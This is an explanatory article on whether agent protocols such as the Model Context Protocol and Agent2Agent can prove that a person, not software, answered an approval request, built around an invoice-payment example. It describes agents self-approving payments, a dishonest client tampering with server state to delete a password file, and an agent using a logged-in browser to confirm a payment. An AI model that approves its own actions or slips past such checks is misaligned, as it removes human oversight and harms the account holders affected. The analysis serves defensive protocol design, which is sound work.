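# How agent protocols can tell whether a person answered a request for human input

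## What it means for a person to have answered

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out steps, such as reading files, calling other software, sending messages and sometimes spending money. It communicates with other software through protocols, which are agreed formats for requests and replies. One of the most common is the Model Context Protocol. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in the protocol's public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that act on the world.

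Some of these protocols let a running task pause to ask a person a question. The point where the task waits for an answer that should come from a person is a human-input slot. A rule, script or model can supply the answer instead, and the receiving software usually gets something that looks the same as an answer a person typed.

### The parties

The simplest case involves a person, an agent, a client and a server. The person gives the agent a task, and the agent decides what to do next. The client is the software on the person's side, such as a desktop app or a coding tool. It receives questions, may show them on a screen, and sends back the replies. The server is the tool or service that asks the question and acts on the answer. Larger set-ups add an orchestrating agent, which directs other agents and receives their requests for input, so a question may pass through several programs before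 it reaches a person, or may never reach one.

Surapani and colleagues rank the parties by authority: the human user, the organisation that configures the agent and supplies its credentials, the orchestrating agent, its sub-agents, and the tools. In this scheme, legitimate authority starts with the human. The orchestrating agent plans the work, but nobody should trust its decisions merely because it made them. The same review distinguishes authentication, which establishes who sent a request, from authorization, which determines whether the sender may do what it requests. A server can therefore identify the calling agent without being able to tell whether any person allowed the call.

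### Information, preference and permission

A task pauses for human input because the agent lacks a fact, a preference or permission. Requests for all three can reach the person through the same sort of dialog box (the Model Context Protocol calls a server's request for user input "elicitation"). An automated answer does different harm in each case.

Suppose a server needs a purchase order number. If the agent finds the right number in the company's files, no harm is done, because the answer only has to be correct. A wrong number causes trouble, but someone can check it against the files and correct it. The less obvious harm is that an agent trying to be helpful may disclose a tax number or home address that the person would have withheld.

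A model can't check a person's preference against a file. If the server offers payment today or at the end of the month, the right answer is whichever the person wants, and the model can only guess from past choices. The guess may be right, but if it is wrong, the person gets an option they would not have chosen and is recorded as having chosen it.

When an agent asks for permission, correctly guessing the person's answer is not enough. A request for approval exists so that someone other than the agent looks at the action before it happens. If the agent supplies the approval itself, no one else checks the action, and any mistake that led the agent to propose it can also lead the agent to approve it.

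A person may have told the agent in advance to approve any bill under a certain sum. An automated "yes" then rests on a human decision, but an earlier and more general one. This arrangement can be sensible, but it causes problems when the server treats the standing instruction as a fresh decision about a particular bill. A request for permission can also look like a request for information. For example, a server may ask for a one-time code sent by email to confirm that the person agrees, but an agent that can read the mailbox can supply the code without anyone having agreed to anything.

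### The invoice

The following example is used throughout. Marta keeps the books for a small company and has set up an agent to pay its invoices. The agent reads an invoice from Supplier A and calls a payment server with the payee and the amount. The server's operator wants a person to confirm payments of this size, so the server holds the payment and asks, "Pay 4,800 euros to Supplier A?" A few seconds later, the server receives "accept".

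The server would receive that same word in many different situations. Marta may have compared the question with the invoice and clicked. She may have clicked without reading, as she did for the previous thirty questions. The client may contain a rule that accepts everything under 5,000 euros. An automated approver, a model that decides approval requests in place of a person, may have approved the payment. Or the agent trying to make the payment may have written the reply.

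Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) explain why the server is in such a weak position in *I-HITL*, a paper on human approval that an agent cannot take over. Their model has a human, a service, and a platform that runs the agent. The human can interact with the platform directly, but every message to the service has to pass through the platform. They assume the worst case, in which the agent controls the platform completely. The service has to determine whether the human was responsible for a given message, which they define as having seen and approved it.

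### Five claims behind one "accept"

Responsibility in that sense bundles several things that come apart in practice. The "accept" in Marta's case might support any of these claims:

1. Some human was present when the answer went out.
2. That human was Marta.
3. Marta saw this request, with this amount and this payee.
4. Her approval covers this payment and no other.
5. The payment company can hold Marta to the approval later, even if she denies it.

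Presence is the easiest to show, but it is weak evidence of who was there. Suppose the payment server requires a touch of the security key plugged into the office computer. Marta's colleague Jonas or a visitor could touch it. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the web standard behind passkeys, defines a test of user presence as a yes-or-no check, typically a touch, that involves no fingerprint, password or PIN.

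If the device checks Marta's fingerprint, the server has good evidence that she was there, but none yet that she saw the request. The client may have shown her "Pay 480 euros to Supplier A?", or a notice that her session had expired. W3C defines user consent as agreement that includes reading and understanding the prompt, and treats the touch or fingerprint as the way a person gives it. But the device detects only the gesture, and a screen that the agent can write to is poor evidence of what Marta saw. This is why there is interest in a trusted display, on which the agent can neither alter nor imitate what the person sees.

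A hostile client can misuse Marta's approval even if the screen showed her the real request. Marta reads "4,800 euros to Supplier A" and agrees, and the client sends "accept". If that reply doesn't specify the amount or the payee, the client can attach it to a different pending request, such as 48,000 euros to Supplier B, or keep it and send it again next month. Action binding prevents this by making the approval valid only for the exact action she approved.

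Finally, suppose everything went properly. Marta saw the payment, approved that payment alone, and the server checked all of it at the time. In March she tells the payment company that she never agreed. If the company's only evidence is a line in its own database, it could have written that line itself. To settle the dispute, the company needs an approval record that would convince someone who trusts neither side. Marta could also use a newer excuse and say that the agent did it. Breckenridge and colleagues model a human who deliberately hands approvals to the agent, out of laziness or to blame it afterwards.

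A mechanism that supports one of the five claims may not support the others, even the ones that come before it. An agent with its own signing key can produce an approval that matches one payment exactly without any person being involved. A contract can make Marta's company liable for whatever its agent accepts, so the payment company can hold Marta's company to the answer without knowing whether anyone saw the question.

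### The cryptographic terms

Most attempts to prove these claims use the same few tools. The definitions below draw on the W3C standard and the *Glossary* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The *Glossary* belongs to the same guideline series as NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025).

To make a digital signature, Marta's phone signs a message with a private key that only it holds, and the payment server checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone changes 4,800 to 48,000 after signing, the check fails. The server never has the private key, so it cannot forge a signature, which makes signatures useful in a dispute. A message authentication code takes less computation and uses a single secret that both sides share. It detects tampering just as well, but either side could have produced the code, so an outsider cannot tell from it which of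 them did.

A signature shows which key signed, but not whether Marta was using it. If the agent can use the key at any time, a valid signature is very little evidence that she answered. NIST also points out that a signature doesn't protect against replay. A signed "accept" stays valid if someone records and resends it.

To prevent replay, the server sends a challenge along with the question. The challenge is a fresh value, often a long random number, that the phone must include in what it signs. The server accepts only a signature over the value it has just issued, so an old approval can't be reused. The signature therefore shows that the phone signed after the server sent the question, but it doesn't show what the question was.

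A hash can tie the signature to a specific payment. It is a short string of fixed length that a function computes from data of any length. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the data, or find two different sets of data that give the same string. The server can compute a hash over "4,800 euros, Supplier A, invoice 1107" and have the phone sign it together with the challenge, so that the signature is valid only for that payment. But people cannot read hashes, so Marta approves a sentence on a screen while her phone signs a string of characters. She has to trust software to make sure that the sentence matches what the phone signs.

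An attestation is a signed, verifiable statement about a key, a device or an event. In the W3C standard, a device that creates a new key for a service can sign the new public key with a second key that serves as evidence of the device's make and capabilities. The payment server can then distinguish a key held in certified hardware from one generated by a script. This matters because W3C allows authenticators, the components that hold keys and sign with them, to consist purely of software, and a report of a touch is only as reliable as the component that makes it. An attestation about the device does not show who is holding it.

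User presence means that someone physically operated the device. User verification means that the device also checked the person's fingerprint, face or PIN. According to W3C, verification does not give the service a concrete identity and shows only that the same user was behind two or more verified uses of a key. Even "the same user" may be more than one person, since several people may have enrolled their fingerprints on a device or may know its PIN. If Jonas knows the PIN to Marta's phone, the server cannot tell which of them used it. The server connects the key to Marta only because someone made that connection when the account was set up, so the link can be no more reliable than that step.

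### A rule that asks for more than presence

Some rules require more than a server confirming that a human was there. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while those systems are in use. Its fifth paragraph is stricter. According to the official text at the European Commission's *Article 14*, the organisation using the system may not act or make a decision based on an identification unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons". Both must have "the necessary competence, training and authority".

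The paragraph covers only remote biometric identification, which means recognising people from their faces, voices or similar traits without their active involvement. The European Commission's *Biometrics* guidance gives the example of matching stadium camera footage against a database after an incident, and excludes unlocking a phone or logging in to a bank. The paragraph does not apply to Marta's invoice, and payments in Europe have their own authentication rules. It also exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses where the two-person check is disproportionate under EU or national law.

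The duty also does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, sets 2 December 2027 as the starting date for this group of systems, while the act's general date is 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

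The paragraph is narrow and postponed, but it shows how far a legal demand for human confirmation can go beyond a touch on a key. It requires two people, and signed approvals from two accounts do not establish that two people acted because, as W3C notes, one person may have access to several accounts. It also requires them to verify "separately", and a second official who clicks because the first one did has arguably verified nothing. A signature does not show competence or training, so a server could learn of them only from an outside source, such as an employer that vouches for its staff. Authority depends on the organisation, so Marta may be who she claims to be and still have no right to approve more than 1,000 euros.

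Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs of these systems must identify the people who carried out the double check. The act's explanatory preamble, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, adds that automatically logging the two verifications could be sufficient, and that one of the two people may be the system's own operator. These allowances keep the burden low, but an automatic log is only as reliable as the software that writes it, which could enter an official's name even if that person checked nothing.

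Inspectors have no settled way to test any of this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes a range from simple checklists to costly empirical studies of whether the oversight works. Two names in a log would satisfy a checklist. An empirical study could add known false matches to the queue and count how many the two officials confirm.

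## The Model Context Protocol: what a server learns from an answer

If Marta's payment server uses the Model Context Protocol, it asks "Pay 4,800 euros to Supplier A?" through elicitation. The current specification dates from 28 July 2026, and its release announcement reports close to half a billion downloads a month of the protocol's main software development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Some services plan to treat answers to elicitation as approval to spend money or delete data. For example, the announcement quotes the head of product at Supabase, a database company, who plans to use elicitation to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data.

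### From tool call to payment

The server has no direct line to Marta, and it can't contact the client on its own initiative either. It can only respond to a call from the client and ask the client to call again with an answer. The Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* sets out the exchange, which for the invoice goes like this:

1. The client calls the server's payment tool with the payee and the amount. The call also lists the features that the client supports, including elicitation.
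2. The server decides that it needs a confirmation and returns an `InputRequiredResult`, which means that the call is unfinished. It contains `inputRequests`, here a single question labelled "confirm" with a yes-or-no field. It can also contain `requestState`, a string in which the server notes how far it has got. The original call is now over.
3. The client obtains an answer.
4. The client makes the same call again under a new request number. It puts the answer in `inputResponses`, under the label "confirm", and returns `requestState` unchanged.
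5. The server reads both and either makes the payment or asks for something else.

The server sees nothing of step 3. It doesn't need to remember anything between the two calls, so different machines can handle them.

The forms can ask for text, numbers, a yes or no, or a choice from a list. Each field can have a default value, which clients that support defaults should fill in before showing the form. If the payment server sets the default to "yes", Marta can submit the server's own answer with one click.

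In the 2025 versions, the server instead sent the question as a separate request and kept a connection open while it waited. Roth, McCaffrey and Zimmerman (2026) explain in *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, the proposal behind the new design, that the answer could arrive at a different machine from the one that was waiting. Many operators of remote servers had avoided elicitation because of the cost of dealing with this. The new design also lets a server ask only while it is handling a call from the client, so every question traces back to something that users "(or their agent) started", as Model Context Protocol (2026) put it in May. The redesign was meant to make servers cheaper to run at scale, and it did not change the reply. An accepted answer already consisted of an action and some content in the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification of June 2025.

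### Two replies compared

A server can also use the exchange for sampling, which means requesting output from the client's language model. The specification's example combines an elicitation request and a sampling request in one message, and the two replies look quite different.

| | Reply to the elicitation | Reply to the sampling request |
|---|---|---|
| What the server asked | The user's GitHub username | The capital of France |
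| Answer | `octocat` | "The capital of France is Paris." |
| How it ended | `action`: `accept` | `stopReason`: `endTurn` |
| Who or what produced it | No field | `role`: `assistant`; `model`: `claude-3-sonnet-20240307` |

The sampling reply names a model. The elicitation reply has no field for its author, so `octocat` could have come from a person at a keyboard, a settings file or the same language model. Marta's "accept" would be just as bare:

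```json
{ "action": "accept", "content": { "confirm": true } }
```

The official libraries follow the same pattern. For the C# library, *Class ElicitResult* lists an action and content, and the action defaults to "cancel" if the program doesn't set one. The Kotlin library also has a field for free-form metadata. A client could write "answered by Marta" there, but the specification gives that label no meaning, and it would be only the client's own claim.

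The server can't check the model name in a sampling reply either. But a client that reports truthfully has a standard place to name the model in that reply, whereas elicitation has none for disclosing that a model answered. The July release deprecated sampling, although it will keep working for at least twelve months.

A remote server can use the access token sent with a client's calls to look up whose account the client is connected to. The Model Context Protocol specification forbids servers to rely on an identity that the client merely states, such as "I am joe@example.com". But the agent's original payment call and the later "accept" come with the same kind of token. The token shows that software connected to Marta's account sent both messages, which would be true whether or not she had seen the question.

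The client also sends its name and version with each call. A server could use these to accept confirmations only from products known to show a dialog, but any program can send the same name, and some coding agents let their users automate the answers.

### What the specification requires of clients

The specification uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations that a developer may depart from with good reason. For elicitation, clients must:

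- show which server is asking;
- give users clear ways to decline and to cancel;
- let users review and change the answers in a form before sending them;
- show the full web address, and get the user's consent, before opening a link.

They only should:

- provide controls for user approval;
- let users decline at any time;
- make clear what the server wants and why;
- check that the answers fit the format of the form.

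The specification does not require a particular "user interaction model", so a desktop app can show a dialog, a command-line tool can print a line of text, and a voice assistant can read the question aloud.

The protocol is less clear about where an answer may come from. It defines "accept" strictly, as meaning that the user "explicitly approved", for example by clicking "Submit" or "OK". "Decline" means the user explicitly refused, and "cancel" means the user dismissed the question without choosing. In the description of the exchange, however, the client gathers information "from the user or other sources" before it retries the call. Read generously, this doesn't permit automated approvals, because the same sentence covers sampling requests, which a model is supposed to answer. But the sentence doesn't limit "other sources" to sampling.

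The sampling rules in the November 2025 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) recommended that there always be a human in the loop who could deny a sampling request. The elicitation rules contained no such sentence, perhaps because their writers assumed that a question for the user would reach the user.

On the better reading, an agent that writes its own "accept" for Marta's payment breaks the specification, because she approved nothing and had no chance to review the answer. A rule that Marta wrote herself, accepting everything under 5,000 euros, is harder to classify, because she approved the rule but never reviewed this reply. The server cannot detect a breach in either case.

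An automated answer to a request for a fact can still be harmless, as with the purchase order number. In an example from Roth and colleagues, a tool closing a software bug as a duplicate requests the number of the original bug. An agent that has just read the bug tracker could supply it.

The official developer guides show how easily the two uses can be confused. The Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests* explains the client side in Python. The developer registers a function, and the library passes each question to it, sends back whatever it returns and repeats this for up to ten rounds by default. The code that made the original call receives only the final result. In the sample, the function returns "accept" and a fixed server region, and the guide notes that the user interface belongs inside a similar function. The fixed answer is an ordinary placeholder in teaching material,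 but it also shows that an automated approver needs one line of code and that a client works without a user interface.

The Model Context Protocol's *input_required* guide for TypeScript tells server developers to treat answers from the client as untrusted. It recommends a format check, which would establish that `confirm` contains true or false but not that a person chose the value. However, a comment in sample code further down describes an accepted reply as proof that "the operator confirmed", and developers who copy the sample would carry that assumption into their own servers.

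### What protecting `requestState` achieves

A server that keeps no memory between calls has to give the client any information it will need later, and the client returns that information with the retry. Roth and colleagues call the client "an untrusted intermediary" in this role, and under the final specification, servers are to treat the returned information as attacker-controlled input.

*Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) shows what can happen otherwise. A server is about to delete files a, b and c. It records that it is at step 1, waiting for confirmation, and sends that note to the client. A dishonest client changes the step to 2 and replaces the three file names with that of the system's password file. The server resumes at step 2, assumes the user has consented, and deletes the password file, which nobody asked it to do.

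A message authentication code prevents this. If S is the state and K is a secret key that only the server's own machines hold, the server computes a tag

t = HMAC(K, S)

and sends S and t together. HMAC is a standard way to build such a code from a hash function. When the client retries, the server computes the tag again from the S it received and refuses the request if the result differs from t. Without K, the client can't produce a valid tag for altered notes. The specification requires protection of this kind wherever the state influences authorisation, access to resources or business logic. The TypeScript library doesn't apply it automatically, but it supplies a function for the purpose.

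A valid tag shows that the server wrote the notes, but someone could still use them in the wrong place. The specification therefore recommends that servers also include in the protected state the account, a short expiry time, and an identifier for the original call, such as a hash of its important details. If Marta's server includes a hash of the payee and the amount, the client can't reuse the state from the 4,800-euro question for a 48,000-euro payment to Supplier B. The client could still send the same state twice before it expires, so a payment server also has to record which states it has already used.

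Roth and colleagues point out that a user may take days or months to answer a question, or may never answer, but the expiry time in the TypeScript guide's example is ten minutes. If Marta is at lunch, her answer arrives too late, whereas an automated answer nearly always meets the deadline.

None of these checks covers the answer. The server computes t before the client has an answer, and the answer comes back in `inputResponses`, which is not part of S. Without the key, the client can still return S and t unchanged along with any answer, so the check passes whether Marta clicked or the agent wrote "accept".

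If the server asks another question, it may write "confirmed" into a new state and protect that too. This preserves the client's claim but doesn't make it more reliable, because the earlier "accept" proves only that the client sent it. The TypeScript guide warns that protected state is "bearer proof of whatever it claims" and advises servers to record only what earlier rounds have proved.

Even so, omitting the state is worse. In the guide's simplest example, a `deploy` tool asks "Deploy to prod?" and keeps no state. It deploys the software if it finds a confirmation among the answers. As the sample is written, a client could include the confirmation in its first call, under the right field name, and the server would deploy without having asked.

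A server can close this gap by requiring the client to return protected state that the server issued with the question. Like a challenge, the returned state shows that the reply came after the question, but it carries no signature from any key linked to Marta.

### Answering on a web page

Elicitation has a second form, URL mode, in which the person answers on a web page outside the client. *URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions* (Barbettini and Dawson, 2025) proposed it for passwords and other credentials, access to third-party services, and payments. The proposal, SEP-1036, became part of the specification in November 2025 through the protocol's procedure for major changes, the Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP).

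In this mode, the payment server sends a web address and a short explanation. The client shows Marta the address and asks whether to open it. If she agrees, the client opens the page in a browser and sends the server an "accept" with no content. That "accept" means only that she consented to open the page, and an agent could produce it as easily as any other "accept". She makes her decision about the payment on the page, and that decision goes straight to the server.

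The server then has to match that decision to the client's call. The 2025 version gave each URL request an identifier and let the server notify the client when the user had finished. The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog lists both as removed. Now the client retries its call, and the server uses the returned state or its own records to check whether Marta has finished.

URL mode is an improvement for the server because it opens a second channel to the person. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that a channel running only through the agent cannot establish human approval. The server writes the page, so the client can't change 4,800 euros to 480 on the way, and the server can tie Marta's click to that one payment.

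The improvement, however, depends on how the client opens the page. It must do so in a way that prevents both itself and the language model from reading the page or what the user types. On iPhones, the specification allows SFSafariViewController, a browser window whose contents the surrounding app can't read, but not WKWebView, which gives the app much more access. The server can't verify which kind of browser window the client used.

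Marta's server may not have to use URL mode, which is required for secrets that grant access or authorise transactions, such as passwords and payment credentials. A "yes" to an invoice isn't a secret, so the rules appear to let the server ask in an ordinary form. However, the specification also describes URL mode as essential for payment processing.

#### The wrong person opens the link

One person can pass a web address to another, and the specification describes an attack that exploits this. Alice and Bob use the same honest server. Alice starts a request that leads to the login page of another service, such as a file storage service. Her client shows her the link, but she tricks Bob into opening it instead. Bob thinks he is connecting his own account and gives permission. The server treats his permission as part of Alice's request and links Bob's file storage to her account.

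To prevent this, the server must make sure that the user who started the request is also the one who completes it. The specification suggests sending the user first to a page on the server's own site, where the check works as follows:

1. The browser sends its session cookie, a piece of data showing which account has logged in there.
2. The server compares that account with the `sub` value, short for "subject", which identifies the user on whose behalf the client made the request.
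3. If the two match, the server sends the browser on to the file-storage service. If Bob has opened Alice's link, they differ and the server stops.

Barbettini and Dawson want servers to verify identity at the start and end of the process. They also rule out relying on anything the user types into the client, since a dishonest client could supply it itself.

This check is a sound defence against Alice because her trick involves two accounts, but it can't tell whether a person or an agent is using an account. Suppose Marta's agent can operate the browser in which she is logged in to the payment site. The agent calls the payment tool under her account, receives the link and opens it. The browser sends her cookie automatically, the accounts match, and the agent clicks "Confirm".

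The rule that keeps the language model away from the page doesn't settle this either, because it applies to the client that opens the link, and the agent may reach the browser through a separate browser-control tool. A logged-in session shows only that someone logged in to Marta's account at some point. She may have logged in on Monday, and the agent may be using the session on Thursday.

URL mode protects Marta best when the page requires something that her agent can't supply, such as a fresh fingerprint check. The server's developers have to add that requirement themselves. WorkOS, which sells login software, points out that the protocol's authorisation rules leave out RFC 9470, an internet standard for checking how recently and how strongly a user has authenticated. The protocol's step-up authorisation procedure deals with tokens that carry too few permissions. A client can complete it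 and get a token with more permissions without showing how recently or how strongly the user authenticated.

### The same design in code editors

The Agent Client Protocol connects coding agents to the editors programmers use. On 24 July 2026, Agent Client Protocol (2026) declared its own version of elicitation stable. It has the same form and URL modes and the same three actions as the Model Context Protocol's version, and its replies also lack a field for who answered. According to the proposal, sharing the design saves work, because editors would have to support Model Context Protocol questions anyway, and gives users a consistent experience.

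A coding agent sends its question directly and waits for the reply, without having to end one call and start another. For web pages, its protocol kept the identifier and completion notice that the Model Context Protocol dropped.

The Agent Client Protocol has a rule that comes close to separating a user's response from a software failure. Its documentation says an editor that can't display a form must return an error and may not send "decline" or "cancel", because those "report a user's choice". The Model Context Protocol is looser, and its examples of "cancel" include a browser that failed to load. The Agent Client Protocol isn't fully consistent, though, because an editor should also send "cancel" when the agent withdraws a question, even if the user did nothing.

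Neither protocol has an equivalent for automated approval. The Agent Client Protocol lets developers define their own actions with names that begin with an underscore, so an editor could send `_accepted_by_rule`, for example. But in the protocol's second version, an agent must treat any action it doesn't recognise as "cancel". An editor's automated answers would therefore fail with most agents if it labelled them this way, but would work if it sent a plain "accept".

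The protocol also keeps permission requests separate from elicitation. Its designers regard permission as a security decision that editors should present in a recognisable way, while elicitation is for clarifications and preferences. The separation doesn't guarantee that a person makes the permission decision, because one of its stated advantages is that editors can apply different policies to the two, such as "always allow file reads".

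Sometimes a question passes through both protocols. For example, a payment server sends a question to a coding agent, which is the server's client under the Model Context Protocol. The agent passes the question to the editor through the Agent Client Protocol, which has a field for linking the question to the tool call it came from. The person answers in the editor, the editor replies to the agent, and the agent writes a new reply, which is all the server receives. The server therefore can't check the answer, even if the editor displayed the question faithfully and reported the person's real response.

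### Proposals for signed answers

In May 2026, the Model Context Protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)* index listed 36 accepted or final proposals. None of their titles concerns signed or attested answers from users, and the July specification has no feature for such answers.

SEP-2787, on tool call attestation, comes closest, but it was still a proposal in May. *feat(attestation): add SEP-2787 reference implementation (proposed shape)*, from the software project vaaraio (2026), implements a version of it that puts a tool call and what the planning software declared about the call in a signed envelope. For Marta's invoice, this could help establish which payment the agent requested, but it would not cover the "accept" that followed.

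*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposed signing every message and verifying agents' identities. The draft was submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, outside the protocol's own procedure, and had an expiry date of 14 September 2026. Such a signature on Marta's "accept" would identify the agent that sent it, but that agent could still have made up the answer.

The protocol's community has noticed this gap. In April, a talk at MCP Dev Summit North America (2026) presented elicitation as a mechanism for security, authorisation and trust, and discussed when and how agents should involve humans. In July, the Agentic AI Foundation noted that the new release had strengthened authorisation and tracing, but that both serve different purposes from attestation.

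Another internet draft, the *PSEA Token Profile* (2026), defines a signed token as proof that a person, present and verified at a device, approved a specific named action at the moment of execution. An elicitation reply lacks this kind of evidence. The draft is separate from the Model Context Protocol, but a server could in principle request such a token on a URL-mode page. The token would tie Marta's approval to the payment of 4,800 euros to Supplier A. It would not show that her screen had displayed that amount and payee, because the draft explicitly leaves compromised displays out of its scope.

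## Agent2Agent: requests for input that pass through other agents

The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol lets agents from different companies give each other work, so a question may pass through several organisations before it reaches Marta, and it may never reach her. Google developed the protocol and later donated it to the Linux Foundation. Its steering committee includes Microsoft, AWS, SAP and IBM, according to DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026). *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), by AGNTCY, an open project that builds identity software for agents, dates version 1.0 to March 2026 and a minor revision to May.

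### How a task stops for an answer

In this protocol, the client is whichever program asks for work, and the server is the agent that does it. The client may be an app with a person in front of it, or another agent. The server opens a task, gives it an identifier and reports its state. Under the A2A specification, a task can end as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. Two further states interrupt it:

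- `TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED` means that the agent needs "additional user input".
- `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` means, according to the list of states, that the task needs authentication. The detailed rules use it more broadly, for example when an agent needs an access token or a human's approval before a destructive action.

In the specification's example of required input, a client asks an agent to book a flight, and the agent pauses the task to ask for the route. The client sends a new message with the same task identifier and the names of two cities, and the agent continues the task. The protocol has no standard "accept", "decline" or "cancel" for such replies, so an agent that asks whether to pay an invoice has to work out from the reply's text whether the answer is yes.

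When an agent needs authorisation, it must normally explain what the authorisation is for. The specification calls whatever the agent receives in response a "credential". Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the credential must reach the agent outside the A2A conversation, preferably over a separate secure connection. The agent may then resume immediately, and the client may not detect this. Asking the client is only a fallback, since an agent that can message a human directly is free to do so.

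Marta's 4,800 euros belong under required authorisation. But a developer could just as easily ask for "input" and treat the text "yes" as approval.

Version 1.0 of Agent2Agent leaves authorisation logic to each implementation. A newer draft passage, which AGNTCY quotes, states that the protocol does not define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. Under the draft, an agent may not treat the pause itself as authorisation or assume that a credential for one step covers later messages in the same task. The rest is left to the agent's developers, the issuer of the credential or an extension to the protocol.

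### Who counts as a "user"

Every message has a role, and the two ordinary values are `ROLE_USER` and `ROLE_AGENT`. The names suggest a person talking to a machine. However, the A2A specification defines `ROLE_USER` only as a message from the client to the server, and `ROLE_AGENT` as one from the server to the client. If the client is an agent and its language model writes the reply, the correct label is still `ROLE_USER`:

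```json
{ "role": "ROLE_USER", "parts": [{ "text": "Yes, pay it." }] }
```

An agent in the middle of a chain is the "agent" to the program that gave it the work and the "user" to the agent it passes work to. A developer or auditor therefore can't infer from `ROLE_USER` in a log that a human sent the message.

Client libraries can add to the confusion about whether a person answered. AG2 is a framework for building agents, and its *Advanced* guide describes required input under the heading "Human-in-the-Loop". When a remote agent asks for input, the library calls a function named `hitl_hook` and continues with whatever text the function returns. The function in the guide waits for someone to type, but a `hitl_hook` that returned a model's output would also work.

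### The invoice across three hops

Suppose Marta tells an orchestrating agent to pay this month's supplier invoices. It hands Supplier A's invoice to a purchasing agent, which matches it with an order and asks the payment company's agent to pay 4,800 euros. Each agent tracks its work in its own task. The payment agent pauses its task and asks for approval, and the request goes first to the purchasing agent.

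| Where the question is | Who may answer | What the next party up receives | What the payment agent can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the purchasing agent | The purchasing agent, or a human, agent or service it contacts | A new request, written by the purchasing agent | Which client authenticated itself and replied |
| With the orchestrating agent | The orchestrating agent, or anyone it contacts | A new request, written by the orchestrating agent | Only what the purchasing agent reports |
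| With Marta's app | Marta, or a rule or model in the app | Whatever the app displays | Only what both agents report |

The A2A specification allows all of these answers. A client may fulfil a request for authorisation directly, contact "another human, agent, or service", or reply to correct or reject the request. If the client is an agent working on a task, it may also pause that task and pass the request to its own client. AGNTCY describes the request as being passed up the chain until it reaches "ultimately someone" who can decide. That is a reasonable expectation, but the specification does not require it, and the first client to receive the request can answer it.

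The wording of a request may change as it passes between agents. Suppose the payment agent asks to pay Supplier A 4,800 euros, the purchasing agent requests approval for "the outstanding supplier payment", and the orchestrating agent asks Marta whether it may finish the monthly invoices. If she says yes and both agents pass her answer back, the payment agent can receive approval for an amount she never saw, without anyone having lied.

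The payment agent can't inspect the agents further up the chain to check, because the protocol is designed to let agents work together without revealing their memory or plans. The task history is also poor evidence, because each agent decides which messages to keep and the specification warns against relying on messages to deliver critical information.

The payment agent can better tell who answered if it contacts Marta through its own channel. The specification recommends delivering credentials separately, partly because a credential passed along the chain is exposed to every agent in it. If the credential has to go through the chain, the specification recommends making it usable only by the agent that requested it, and encrypting it if it is sensitive. These measures protect the credential from theft, but they don't show whether Marta, a colleague or an automated approver obtained it.

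MuleSoft's commercial *A2A In-Task Authorization Code Policy*, written for version 0.3 of the protocol, already requires a second credential. It uses OAuth's authorisation code flow, in which a user normally logs in on a web page. As with URL mode in the Model Context Protocol, an agent that controls a browser where Marta is already logged in may be able to complete that step.

### The case for letting the orchestrating agent answer

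Only the questions that need Marta's attention should go to her. If the payment agent needs the purchase order number, the orchestrating agent may have it in the instructions she gave that morning. She may also have told it that she prefers to pay at the end of the month. The payment agent has only the last request in the chain, so the orchestrating agent is often better placed to answer.

The orchestrating agent may have the authority too, if Marta has given it a standing instruction to approve invoices up to 5,000 euros. It can also catch mistakes, because it did not propose the payment and can compare the purchasing agent's request with the original instruction.

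That check is weaker than a human's. Both agents may run on the same model and read the same forged invoice, in which case the orchestrating agent would probably repeat the mistake. Surapani and colleagues add that authority should only narrow as it passes from one party to the next. An orchestrating agent with a limit of 5,000 euros can't give the purchasing agent permission to spend 10,000.

The payment agent therefore needs to know the basis for the orchestrating agent's answer. "Marta's standing instruction covers this" and "Marta approved this a minute ago" are both legitimate answers, but a payment company might accept the first only for small sums. In the core protocol, both can arrive as the same "yes" from `ROLE_USER`.

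### Amazon's gateway as a relay

Requests for input can also pass through relays under the Model Context Protocol. Amazon's AgentCore gateway, for example, sits between a company's agents and the servers they call. According to AWS's *Use elicitation with your AgentCore gateway*, it forwards the server's question to the client under a new identifier, then forwards the client's answer to the server. The gateway advertises elicitation to the server only if the client has declared support for it, and only in the modes the client supports.

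In the July 2026 version of the protocol, the gateway also forwards `requestState`, data the server wrote for its own later use, without storing it, and leaves the server to protect it. With the 2025 versions, the gateway rejects an answer that matches no pending question, but it lets through an automated "accept" to a question that is pending.

So the gateway solves a delivery problem but adds no evidence of who answered, and the server has one more program to trust.

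AWS advises server developers to plan for clients that don't support elicitation, for instance by using default values or skipping the operation. Default values may be fine for a missing preference. For a payment or a deletion, only skipping is safe, because a default of "yes" would let the operation go ahead without anyone being asked.

The sample code shows how easily software can answer a request meant for a person. In the form-mode samples, an agent asks a tool to delete a file called `important-file`, and the server requests confirmation. Four of the five samples print the question and return "accept" with `confirm` set to true. One of those four has a comment telling the developer to prompt the user, and the fifth sample calls a function to get the user's input. The four fixed answers are placeholders, like the one in the Model Context Protocol's own Python guide, but they approve a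 deletion.

### Signed records along the chain

Some designers want each request to carry proof of the human authorisation behind it. *HDP* (Human Delegation Provenance; Dalugoda, 2026) proposes a token that starts with a person's authorisation and gains one signed record for every agent that passes the work on.

For the invoices, an issuer, such as the software Marta's company uses to authorise its agents, would create a token with four main parts:

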